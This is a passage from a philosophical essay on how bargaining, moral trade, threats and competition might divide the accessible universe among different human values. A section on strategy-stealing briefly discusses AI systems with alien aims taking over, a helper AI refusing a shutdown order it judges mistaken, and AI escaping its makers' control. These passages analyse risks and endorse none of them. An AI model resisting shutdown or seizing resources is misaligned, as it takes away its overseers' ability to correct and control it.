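|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2% | 0.01, 0.70 | 0.99, 0.998 |
| 10% | 1.0% | 0.10, 0.91 | 0.90, 0.99 |
| 50% | 3.1% | 0.50, 0.97 | 0.50, 0.97 |
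| 90% | 9.4% | 0.90, 0.99 | 0.10, 0.91 |
| 99% | 30% | 0.99, 0.998 | 0.01, 0.70 |

Even with a 99% chance of winning, the satiable party would give up 70% of the universe to avoid a 1% risk of ending up with nothing.

Forethought suggests that a deal of this kind might be possible even if one group were a much smaller minority than the other. An extreme case supports this. Suppose ten billion people bargain over the accessible universe, and if they can't agree, they will fight, each with an equal chance of winning it all. One has a linear value, and each of the others has a satiable value that one star system half satisfies. The Nash rule gives the linear person about 80% of the universe and everyone else about 40 billion star systems each. This result holds only if nobody else has even a weak linear value.

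### When satiable people already own most of the universe

These deals work because the satiable party risks losing everything in a fight. Without that risk, the linear party has much less to offer. If the satiable party securely holds 99% of all resources, it already achieves 0.99999 of its best outcome. More territory can't meaningfully improve that, so the linear party, which holds the remaining 1%, can't get more galaxies by offering some of its own.

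But going from 99% of the universe to 50% reduces the satiable party's value by only about 0.001, so the linear party can get half the universe by offering anything the satiable party values slightly more than that.

One is protection. Suppose the satiable party has a 1% chance of losing everything in some disaster, and the linear party can reduce this to 0.8% by guarding it or building refuges. The satiable party would then gain from any deal that left it at least a third of the universe.

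Another is location. Forethought points out that some groups might care more about resources in our solar system than in distant galaxies, while others might not care where their resources are. A total utilitarian who owned a small piece of the solar system could trade it for a thousand galaxies, and both sides would think they had got a good deal.

Time works the same way. Someone with a pure time preference of 1% a year values a benefit 2.5 million years from now, about the time light takes to reach us from the Andromeda galaxy, at less than 10^-10,000 of the same benefit today. She should be willing to trade her claim to Andromeda for a small benefit now, such as a good dinner. She will get more if several patient buyers with rival linear values compete for the claim, because each would rather raise their bid than lose the galaxy to another.

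The linear party can also offer to change its conduct. Someone whose own needs are met might still care that no one anywhere keeps animals in misery. Total utilitarians could promise to prevent this in their galaxies with little loss to their own goals, much as Paul gave up meat.

If a slight gain is enough to make satiable owners sell galaxies, a little generosity might be enough to make them give galaxies away. Bostrom and colleagues described this as epsilon-magnanimity. But owners who found a universe full of identical blissful minds even slightly distasteful would refuse, because they would lose almost nothing by keeping the galaxies empty.

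### Two linear values

When two parties have linear values and no single use of resources serves both, they have little to bargain about, and the only gain always available to them is avoiding waste. Each expects 0.5 of the universe from an even fight, and any way of dividing it gives them shares that add up to 1, so one can gain only if the other loses. But if the fight would destroy a fifth of the universe, each would expect only 0.4, and an even split would be better for both.

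Any other gain requires using resources in a way that serves both values. Forethought suggests that hedonists, who might care only about bliss, and people who care mainly about wisdom could create a society whose members are both very blissful and very wise. If this achieved 80% of the possible value on each view, both sides would prefer it to an even split. But Forethought doubts that such compromises exist for most pairs of linear values, since the best use of resources for each is probably very specific.

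Similar values can make a deal harder. Forethought gives the example of two people who both value worship but worship different gods. No act of worship serves both, so either would find it easier to trade with someone who cares mostly about the environment. Total utilitarians who disagree about which experiences are best are in the same position.

In its essay on moral public goods, Forethought observes that even a perfect compromise between two equal parties can at most double what each achieves. A hundredfold gain would require a hundred parties and a use of resources that was nearly ideal for all their values.

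The essay proposes another kind of deal for large groups. Suppose a million people each own a distant galaxy. Each cares most about creating copies of themselves, but also cares a thousandth as much about something everyone values, such as civilisations of happy people. If they act separately, everyone makes copies and gets a value of 1. If they agree to devote every galaxy to happy civilisations, each gets a value of 1,000, because each of the million galaxies is worth a thousandth to them. Forethought calls such goods *moral public goods*, because everyone who wants them to exist benefits no matter who provides them.

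These deals need a lot of people. In another of Forethought's examples, ten billion people share $100 trillion. Each has diminishing returns to spending on personal needs, values each dollar spent on copies at 0.025, and values each dollar that anyone spends on the shared good at 5 × 10^−12. Without an agreement, they spend $4 trillion on personal needs, $96 trillion on copies and nothing on the shared good. If they agree to match each other's contributions, each dollar a person gives to the shared good brings in almost ten billion more. Together, those dollars are worth 0.05 to that person, twice as much as a dollar spent on copies. So they spend $1 trillion on personal needs and $99 trillion on the shared good. With fewer than five billion people, the shared good would get nothing even with matching.

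Everyone would like the others to pay for a shared good. Governments usually solve this problem by taxing people. Forethought had hoped that advanced AI would make voluntary contracts work instead, but found the problem surprisingly hard to escape. Someone could even avoid paying by altering their own mind to stop caring about the shared good.

The argument also depends on how people's spending responds to prices. Forethought notes that one can model people's behavior today by assuming they spend a fixed fraction of their resources on each kind of good, whatever its price. Such people wouldn't spend any more on the shared good if it became ten billion times cheaper. Billionaires seem to give away a steady 6%, which fits this pattern but is weak evidence for it.

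A total utilitarian benefits only if the shared good is close to what she considers the best use of resources. If people converge on something she finds worthless, the agreement could leave her with less than if everyone had pursued their own interests.

### Keeping the agreement

Ord thinks lack of trust is the main practical obstacle to moral trade, and he distinguishes two kinds of trust. *Factual trust* is confidence that the other side is keeping its promise. Paul can't easily check whether Victoria is still donating. *Counterfactual trust* is confidence that the other side wouldn't have done the same thing without the deal. Paul might have been about to give up meat anyway, and even he may not know. Contracts and penalties help with factual trust but do little for counterfactual trust, which is harder to establish in longer deals.

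There is particular reason to worry that consequentialists, who judge acts only by their results, would break a deal. Ord notes that most forms of consequentialism imply that they should if nobody can enforce the deal and breaking it wouldn't harm their reputation. Total utilitarianism is one of these forms, so it might seem foolish to let total utilitarians have nearly every galaxy in exchange for a promise.

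Total utilitarians would gain very little by breaking a promise to leave the Milky Way alone. It is one of 20 billion galaxies, so they would be better off keeping the promise if breaking it created more than a one in 20 billion chance of losing the rest. The Milky Way's inhabitants would have little reason to attack anyone, because they would already have nearly all they want. The same division between two linear parties would be much less stable, since the party with one galaxy would still want the others.

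Promises about conduct are much harder to enforce. If total utilitarians a billion light-years away start treating animals cruelly, nobody here will find out for a billion years. Forethought thinks superintelligent machines could make iron-clad contracts possible and find good trades that people would miss. MacAskill is mostly imagining bargains made before widespread space settlement, in which people trade claims on resources that nobody has reached yet. Settlers could then build the terms into their first probes, but the terms, like the instruction to turn to welfare later, would have to survive the whole expansion intact.

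Experience with moral trade is limited. In the 2000 and 2004 American presidential elections, websites let voters in different states swap votes. A Ralph Nader supporter in a closely fought state could vote for Al Gore if a Gore supporter in a safe state voted for Nader. Ord reports that thousands of people used these sites, although some closed for fear of prosecution before a court ruled that they were legal. In 2012, a site called Repledge planned to match donations to opposing political parties and send the money to charities instead, but it shut down before anyone could trade. Ord finds it striking that so little trade is based on moral differences, which suggests that bargains that look good in theory often don't happen.

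Even successful bargains are good only by the standards of the people who make them. Ord accepts that a moral trade can make the world worse according to everyone else, though he thinks this is unlikely to outweigh the benefits if people of all views take part. Forethought worries that if only a few people have power, some views will have nobody to bargain for them. Under majority voting, a majority could also ban something that it cares little about but a minority values highly.

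### Threats

Someone who can make the default worse for the other side can also demand more. Suppose two people, Alice and Bob, have linear values and each securely owns half of all resources. Alice threatens to spend a tenth of all resources on something Bob finds terrible, such as mistreating animals, unless he gives her some of his. By his standards, a unit of resources spent this way does ten times as much harm as a well-used unit does good. If Bob refuses and Alice carries out the threat, she has 0.4 left to use, and the outcome is worth 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 to Bob. If we take this as the default, the Nash rule gives Alice 95% of all resources and Bob 5%, because each then gains 0.55 over the default.

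The threat works only because a unit spent on harm does more harm than a well-used unit does good. If the two amounts were equal, both would be left with 0.4 and the rule would still recommend an even split. If Bob made the same threat back, the split would also be even, but each would have committed to doing something terrible if talks broke down.

Threats can do a great deal of damage if someone carries them out. MacAskill considers a future in which people devote 1% of all resources to the worst possible uses. If good and bad count equally, this reduces the value of the future by only two percentage points. If bads count 100 times as much as goods, it makes the future worse than nothing. His own rough estimate, which takes uncertainty between moral views into account, is that bads should count 4 to 10 times as much. If everything else went perfectly, the future would then achieve 89% to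 95% of its potential, so carrying out threats on this scale would be very bad but wouldn't ruin the future.

Bounded views can be far more vulnerable to threats. As we saw, people who count goods and bads separately may lose half of the best possible outcome to a single bad star system, so one small threat carried out anywhere could do that much damage.

Forethought also points out that people with the right moral view may be less willing than others to make threats, and so could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody ever carried out a threat.

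Threats are hard to distinguish from honest trades. Ord's example is a man who doesn't think animals matter and starts eating meat so that others will pay him to stop. Ord doubts that this would make moral trade harmful overall, because people would stop making offers if they thought the offers made things worse. That is a good reply for an ordinary market, where a reputation for refusing to pay discourages others from trying, but it is less reassuring in a single bargain over the universe, where there are no later attempts to discourage and an extortionist might bet that the victim will give in.

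Laws against blackmail could help, but MacAskill notes that existing legal systems don't prohibit every threat that destroys value. For example, it is legal to ask someone for money because you will be distressingly sad without it. He also isn't sure that everyone would accept a legal system that reliably prevented such threats. Forethought says it hasn't studied threats in depth and that there is little public research on them, partly because learning about the subject can make threats more likely. The effect of threats is therefore one of the least certain parts of the case for optimism about bargaining.

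### When the bargain happens

People with a strong satiable want and a weak linear one will ask for more as they get richer. Forethought points out that in a Nash bargain held now, such people might get most of what they want from goods that soon satisfy them. Once they had those goods, they would want extra resources only for their linear want and would be much harder to satisfy.

Suppose the satiable party from the first example also has a linear want, so that owning everything would add 0.01 to its value. If it bargains with a purely linear party when the alternative is an even fight for everything, the Nash rule still gives it about 3% of the universe. If they instead wait until each securely holds 10% and would fight only over the remaining 80%, the party with mixed wants no longer risks losing what it needs most, and the rule gives it about 39%, even though neither side's values have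 changed.

Total utilitarians therefore have reason to bargain early, while other people still have urgent needs. But an early deal might be unfair to those people, who don't yet know what they will want when they are a million times richer. Someone who gave up her claim to distant galaxies might later want copies of herself in all of them.

MacAskill sees an advantage in this ignorance. Since nobody knows what they would want after long reflection, people might agree to be guided by some widely endorsed way of reflecting. They would be less willing to do so once they knew what conclusions they would reach. Agreeing early on how to decide may therefore be fairer than dividing up galaxies early.

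### Bargains across possible universes

People can also bargain before they know how large the universe is. Suppose Tom is a total utilitarian with almost no time preference, and Eve is self-interested and impatient. They think the universe is equally likely to support only a limited amount of life and computation or vastly more. They agree that Tom will give Eve his entire fortune of $1 million if the universe turns out to be small, and Eve will give Tom $100,000 if it turns out to be large. Eve likes the odds, and Tom does too because money could help him do far more good in a large universe.

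On current estimates, the universe would count as small, because the number of computations anyone could ever do is finite. So if Tom and Eve had made their bet, Tom would now have to pay.

In *Beyond Astronomical Waste*, Dai recalls suggesting that a total utilitarian could treat our universe as the small one and act as though they had already made such a bet. The idea also applies to a single person who is unsure what is right. We can model this uncertainty as a parliament where each moral view has delegates in proportion to how likely it seems to be correct. The total utilitarian delegates would have traded their votes in small universes for votes in large ones, so they should have little influence in our small universe.

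The obvious objection is that nobody made the deal. Tom would have been wise to accept the bet, but once he knows the universe is small, paying Eve would only make things worse by his standards. This is an extreme version of the problem of counterfactual trust, because Eve's entire contribution would have come in a larger universe that doesn't exist.

The argument also proves too much. However large our universe is, we could imagine a larger one, and if there had been any chance of an infinite universe, the total utilitarian delegates might have sold all their votes in every finite one. They would then have no influence in any universe that people could measure and find finite. I think the argument gives some people with mixed moral views a reason to put less weight on astronomical stakes, but gives a committed total utilitarian little reason to give up galaxies.

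A similar trade within a single universe would have the opposite effect. Suppose 1% of people make decisions that matter 1,000 times as much as anyone else's, which gives them about 91% of all influence. A view concerned with whether each person keeps their promises gives everyone's conduct equal weight, but an aggregative view gives most of the weight to that 1%. People unsure between the two views could agree to follow the aggregative one if they became powerful and to keep their promises strictly otherwise. Aggregative values would then guide the decisions that determine who gets the galaxies.

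People could also bet on facts that nobody knows yet, such as how many galaxies aliens have already settled, as long as they agree to the bet before anyone finds out. Suppose humanity is equally likely to be able to reach 20 billion empty galaxies or only 20 million, and that a group with logarithmic values and a group with linear values each own half of whatever is available. They could agree that the logarithmic group gets all the galaxies if there are 20 million and 30% of them if there are 20 billion. The logarithmic group is better off because doubling its share in one case outweighs losing two fifths of it in the other. The linear group's expected number of galaxies rises by about 40%.

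## Which human values would keep how much of the future?

If people with satiable values sell or give away distant galaxies, most of the universe goes to people with insatiable values. The share each linear view receives then depends on how many other linear views it competes with, and hardly at all on how many people have satiable values.

### One claim among many

Forethought roughly guesses that if 1 in N people have altruistic preferences when the bargaining takes place, altruists make up about 10 in N of the people with roughly linear preferences of any kind. For example, if altruists are 0.1% of all people, they are about 1% of those with roughly linear preferences. If everyone has equal bargaining power and people with satiable preferences take almost nothing, altruists end up with about 200 million galaxies, which is 1% of the accessible universe and gives them about 1% of the value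 of their best outcome.

The guess implies that roughly one person in ten has linear preferences. That isn't absurd, since between 8% and 39% of people in Bain and Bongiorno's survey wanted as much money as they could get, although people with logarithmic preferences would give the same answer. Altruists would hold about 0.26% of the linear claims if 39% of people had linear preferences, and 10% if only 1% did.

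Forethought gives reasons for both higher and lower figures. Values on a cosmic scale are rare today, and altruists are unusually likely to hold them. But great wealth and superintelligent advice could give many more people linear preferences, including selfish ones. If everyone ended up with linear preferences, the altruists' share would be back to 0.1%. Altruists might also disagree with each other. If they were split evenly among ten views that regard each other's projects as worthless, each view would get a tenth of the altruists' share.

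A satiable minority of the same size does much better. A thousandth of today's population is about 8 million people. If each needed 99 star systems to be 99% satisfied, together they would use less than 1% of the Milky Way.

Altruists could also do better than 1% through the joint projects described in Forethought's essay on moral public goods, if those projects came close to the altruists' ideal.

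### How good would the future be on average?

In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill estimated that the expected value of the future, given survival, is less than 1% of what it might be. According to Forethought, he moved closer to 10% after encountering some of the arguments in *Convergence and Compromise*, then settled on 5% to 10% after analysing them in more depth.

The case for optimism starts from the fact that people can hit narrow targets if they aim at them. Very few ways of shaping metal produce an aeroplane, yet people build them routinely. A very good future might be an equally narrow target and still come about if enough people wanted it and knew what it was.

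Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that most people will converge on the same target. People now agree about health, wealth and autonomy partly because these are useful for almost any purpose. That agreement could end once everyone has plenty of them and pursues what they ultimately want. Moral reflection has barely begun, so people's views may still move far apart, just as two people who set out from the same spot are close together after ten metres but may be far apart after 100 miles.

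Even if objective moral truths exist, they might not solve this problem. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect that the truth would seem alien to most people, so people might refuse to learn it, or learn it and not act on it. If there are no such truths, people who start from different intuitions and reflect in different ways have little reason to reach the same moral views.

They put more hope in a minority that converges on the right view and trades with everyone else. If nobody carried out destructive threats, they think trade could bring about a mostly great future on every kind of view they consider except the linear ones. If people spent even a small but meaningful fraction of resources on carrying out threats, the outlook would be good only on bounded views that subtract bads from goods before applying the ceiling and don't weigh bads very heavily.

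An average of 5% to 10% may not describe a typical future. A 5% chance of a nearly perfect future and a 95% chance of one worth 1% as much also average about 6%. The estimate seems to be an average of this kind, since most of the optimism comes from scenarios in which convergence or trade works well.

MacAskill uses such figures to compare two ways of improving the future. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, and that if it does, the future is worth 10% of the best feasible one. Removing all the risk would add 20% × 10%, or 2% of the best feasible value. Making every surviving future as good as feasible would add 80% × 90%, or 72%, which is 36 times as much. Raising the 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing all the risk. He thinks the strongest argument against his view is that such improvements are hard to make.

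The comparison reverses for someone with satiable values. If survival alone would give her 99% of what she wants, removing the risk adds 19.8 percentage points and perfecting the future adds only 0.8, so survival matters about 25 times as much.

### Copying the rival's strategy

Bargaining only helps people whose rivals are willing to bargain. Some rivals, including AI systems with very different aims, might try to take over instead. The hope that people could still keep their share depends on Christiano's (2019) strategy-stealing assumption, which came up earlier with the Locusts.

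The name comes from game theory. In some symmetrical games where an extra move never hurts, the second player can't have a winning strategy, because the first player could make any move and then use that strategy herself. Similarly, people could copy whatever a rival with equal resources does to gain long-run influence. They would aim for flexible influence, which they can use later for whatever they decide they want.

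Suppose people hold 90% of all resources and an AI system with alien aims holds 10%. The human holdings then amount to nine blocks, each as large as the AI's. If every block gains influence as effectively as the AI does, the nine blocks and the AI all have the same prospects, so people can expect to keep 90%. Each human value would also keep its initial share, so a value that started with 1% would still have 1%.

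The assumption can fail because some strategies are hard for people to copy. As with the Locusts, a rival may gain from burning resources that others want to use. People also need AI helpers as capable as the rival. If an AI that reliably serves human aims takes longer to build or performs worse, every human block falls behind.

A capable helper might still have to follow bad instructions. Christiano proposes that it act on what its owner would want after reflection, which includes staying in control and acquiring useful resources. But a helper that acts on its own judgement of what the owner would want could refuse an order to shut down because it considers the order a mistake.

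Many people also care little about the distant future. If the people in the example devote only a tenth of their 90% to long-term influence, while the AI devotes all of its 10%, they compete with 9 units against 10, and the human share drops to about 47%. Christiano saw this as a one-time advantage for the AI, since the shares would hold steady afterwards. A total utilitarian would still lose nearly half the value she could have expected, but most people with satiable values would barely notice.

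Christiano also worried that people would hand their resources to an AI that seemed like a good idea at the time. Those resources would then serve the AI's aims, even if other people knew how to build a trustworthy one.

A group's share of resources does not protect it from a rival who can destroy everything with very few resources. Physicists have speculated about vacuum decay, a collapse of space into a lower-energy state that would spread at nearly the speed of light. If anyone could trigger it, then unless someone policed every settlement, a group with a millionth of all resources could end the future of every other group, whether that group held a village or a billion galaxies.

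### Which values does settlement favour?

Even if every group could copy every strategy, some would refuse to. The *grabby values selection thesis* is the claim that, other things equal, values that make their holders better at expanding will be more common among those who end up with the most resources. "Grabby" agents are inclined to seize and settle new territory.

This selection can happen within a civilisation or between civilisations. It probably has more scope within one, because many groups compete over many generations. If a civilisation fixes its values early, only selection between civilisations remains. That may be weak, because the speed of light limits how far ahead the most expansionist civilisations can get.

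The thesis is close to a truism, so the important question is how strong the selection is. It seems weak among values whose holders can postpone what they want, like the Eudaimonians, who plan to settle now and create welfare later. It should be much stronger against people who object to expansion itself, for example because they don't want to pollute untouched planets.

Competition could also work against people who refuse to take a necessary step. Suppose the only route to the most advanced technology involves creating minds that suffer. People who refuse to create them would fall behind people who don't care, or who accept temporary suffering to get the technology. If another route avoids the suffering, those who refuse could take it and lose little, but nobody knows whether one exists.

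Caution may be a similar handicap. People who want to expand only if they can do it safely would be slower than competitors willing to expand by any means. They could instead join those competitors and try to make the project safer, but the others may push them out for slowing it down.

Some filters work in the other direction. A civilisation that readily risks nuclear war may destroy itself before it settles anywhere. If AI systems escape their makers' control, their values may have little to do with the ones that made their makers successful. The one available example is also inconclusive, because the people now competing to build general AI are perhaps grabbier than average, but not drastically so.

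Competition doesn't always leave a single winner. *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* gives the example of plankton, which compete fiercely in an ocean that is much the same everywhere and yet remain very diverse. One reason is *frequency-dependent selection*, in which a species' advantage shrinks as it becomes common because others gain by specialising to counter it.

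Millidge also argues that competition created many human values. A group that cooperates can beat individuals who don't, so evolution favoured affection, along with anger at those who cheat. Many other mammals have similar drives. He thinks competing AI systems might develop similar values if they had roughly equal power, dealt with each other repeatedly, could gain from trade and couldn't calculate the best moment to betray each other. The last condition matters because rules like "do not steal" are useful to agents who can't work everything out. He expects much of this to disappear if AI systems could read each other's minds or merge.

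This is a reason to doubt that competition strips away everything people care about. But the argument applies to values that help agents deal with others who can help or hurt them. Someone who keeps every promise to her neighbours may still care nothing for beings who can't make promises. Forethought observes that much past moral progress came from mistreated groups protesting and organising, which the roughly 200 million chickens people slaughter each day can't do. Concern for such beings would need another source of support.

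### Five kinds of value compared

The table assumes that people keep their agreements and can defend small territories with few resources. If attackers have the advantage, satiable values lose their protection.

| Values | Use for distant galaxies | Main strength in competition | Main weakness | Likely share of resources | Likely share of their own best outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total utilitarian | Unlimited | Patience, and welfare that can wait | Few holders, who may disagree about the best use | Large for their numbers, perhaps 1% in total | About the same as their share of resources |
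| Suffering-focused | Preventing misery there | Others can often avoid misery cheaply | May refuse to expand, and vulnerable to threats | Small | Nearly all if others avoid misery, otherwise very low |
| Person-affecting | Little or none | Needs little | No reason to save beyond their own needs | Tiny | Nearly all while they are safe |
| Traditional | Little, unless they want as many followers as possible | Large families and loyal communities | Children who leave | Small | Nearly all if others leave them alone |
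| Status-seeking | As many as it takes to outrank rivals | Strong reason to save and expand | Waste on contests | Possibly large | High for a few winners, low for the rest |

Total utilitarians are the only group here whose success depends almost entirely on their share of resources. The 1% figure comes from Forethought's guess with N = 1,000, and it would be lower if pure expanders reached many galaxies first.

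People with suffering-focused values have the widest range of outcomes. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) argues that they could benefit from compromise instead of a winner-take-all fight. For example, suppose they own 1% of all resources, and everyone else would have to give up 2% of theirs to run their galaxies without misery. The 1% could compensate the owners of about half of those galaxies, and would achieve more if it went first to places where preventing misery took the fewest resources. But their willingness to trade resources for less suffering would also give others a reason to threaten to cause it.

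People with person-affecting values might need more than the table suggests, especially if they also care about the people whom others create. Some might want to live for billions of years, which would require a lot of energy, but far less than a galaxy's worth each.

A commenter in *Tyler Cowen on effective altruism December 2022*, an online discussion, expects social conservatives to inherit the future because traditional groups often have many children. Another replies that this will happen only if people form their political values early and keep them for life. A simple calculation supports the reply. Suppose couples in a traditional group raise three children while other couples raise two. If all the children stay, the group grows from 1% of the population to half in about 11 generations, or roughly 340 years. If a third of them leave in each generation, the group never grows.

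Most traditional people probably need only a small, lasting community that shares their way of life, and birth rates well above replacement could make up for many people leaving. Followers of a faith that demands universal conversion are harder to satisfy, because even one distant civilisation that refused would prevent complete success.

Only one person can own the most galaxies, but many status-seekers could succeed if they competed in separate contests, such as chess, art or local politics. A planet has room for many such contests. Millidge adds that envy helps maintain cooperation by making people resist anyone who becomes too powerful. If he is right, everyone else may unite against a status-seeker who starts to win.

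### Would a universe of hedonium count?

If total utilitarians who care only about pleasure won most of the accessible universe, they would fill it with hedonium. Some people today want that outcome, so human-like values, as defined at the start, would have survived. But there would be no friendships, families or conversations, and most people today might not recognise their own values in it.

The argument against counting it as a success is that human value is complex and fragile. People care about love, knowledge, freedom, novelty, beauty and much else, and a future that lacks one of these could lose most of its worth even if it has plenty of the others. For example, a life of endless pleasure with no new experiences might seem worthless to someone who wants to discover things.

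Whether fragility follows from complexity depends on how the goods combine. Suppose a rich human life scores 1 on each of ten goods, and hedonium made from the same resources scores 1,000 on pleasure and 0 on the other nine. Adding the scores gives the rich life 10 and the hedonium 1,000, while multiplying them gives the rich life 1 and the hedonium 0. So someone who values all ten goods could still prefer hedonium if enough of one good can make up for the lack of the others. To reject it, she has to hold that some goods are worth little without the rest, or that extra pleasure soon stops adding much.

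Utilitarians can reply that people reject hedonium only because they can't imagine it. Nobody has felt pleasure a thousand times more intense than the best moment of an ordinary life, and we are bad at intuitively adding up benefits across huge numbers of beings. People altered to feel such pleasure might agree that it was worth filling a universe with. If they still disagreed, a fair-minded utilitarian should become less confident.

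One objection is that we could also change people to love paperclips, and their enthusiasm would prove nothing. The utilitarian can answer that giving someone a new experience and letting her judge it is different from rewriting her judgement. This distinction is reasonable, but the two can be hard to separate. MacAskill notes that some experiences, as in drug addiction, cause strong desire in people who don't consider them valuable, and that researchers have made mice strongly desire painful stimuli. So if a person tried hedonium and wanted more, that might not mean she judged it good.

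Many people also value sad films, hard exercise and experiences outside their comfort zone, although parts of these are unpleasant. If they cared only about pleasantness, they would have to be wrong about why they value such things.

Hedonists also have to decide what hedonium is. MacAskill quotes the philosopher Derek Parfit, who listed pleasures such as satisfying an intense thirst, listening to music and knowing that one's child is happy, and concluded that they "do not contain any distinctive common quality". If Parfit is right, two hedonists who agree that only pleasure matters may want to fill the universe with different experiences, in minds of different sizes. If one hedonist's version were chosen, it could be nearly worthless even to most other hedonists.

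Forethought considers it less plausible than many people think that, after enough reflection, humans would agree with each other but aliens and AI systems wouldn't agree with us. If the best future is a very narrow target, shared human preferences are too vague to lead everyone to it. That would take something stronger, such as decisive arguments or the felt goodness of certain experiences, which could persuade aliens and AI systems too. Without such a guide, a stranger's descendants could use the galaxies in ways as worthless to you as an AI's would be.

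Some people who object to hedonium would be content if rich human lives continued somewhere. Forethought recommends giving easily satisfied views at least a small fraction of all resources. The Milky Way would be more than enough for someone who wants her community to flourish, but not for someone who thinks each additional rich life matters as much as the last, because she would consider the other galaxies almost entirely wasted.
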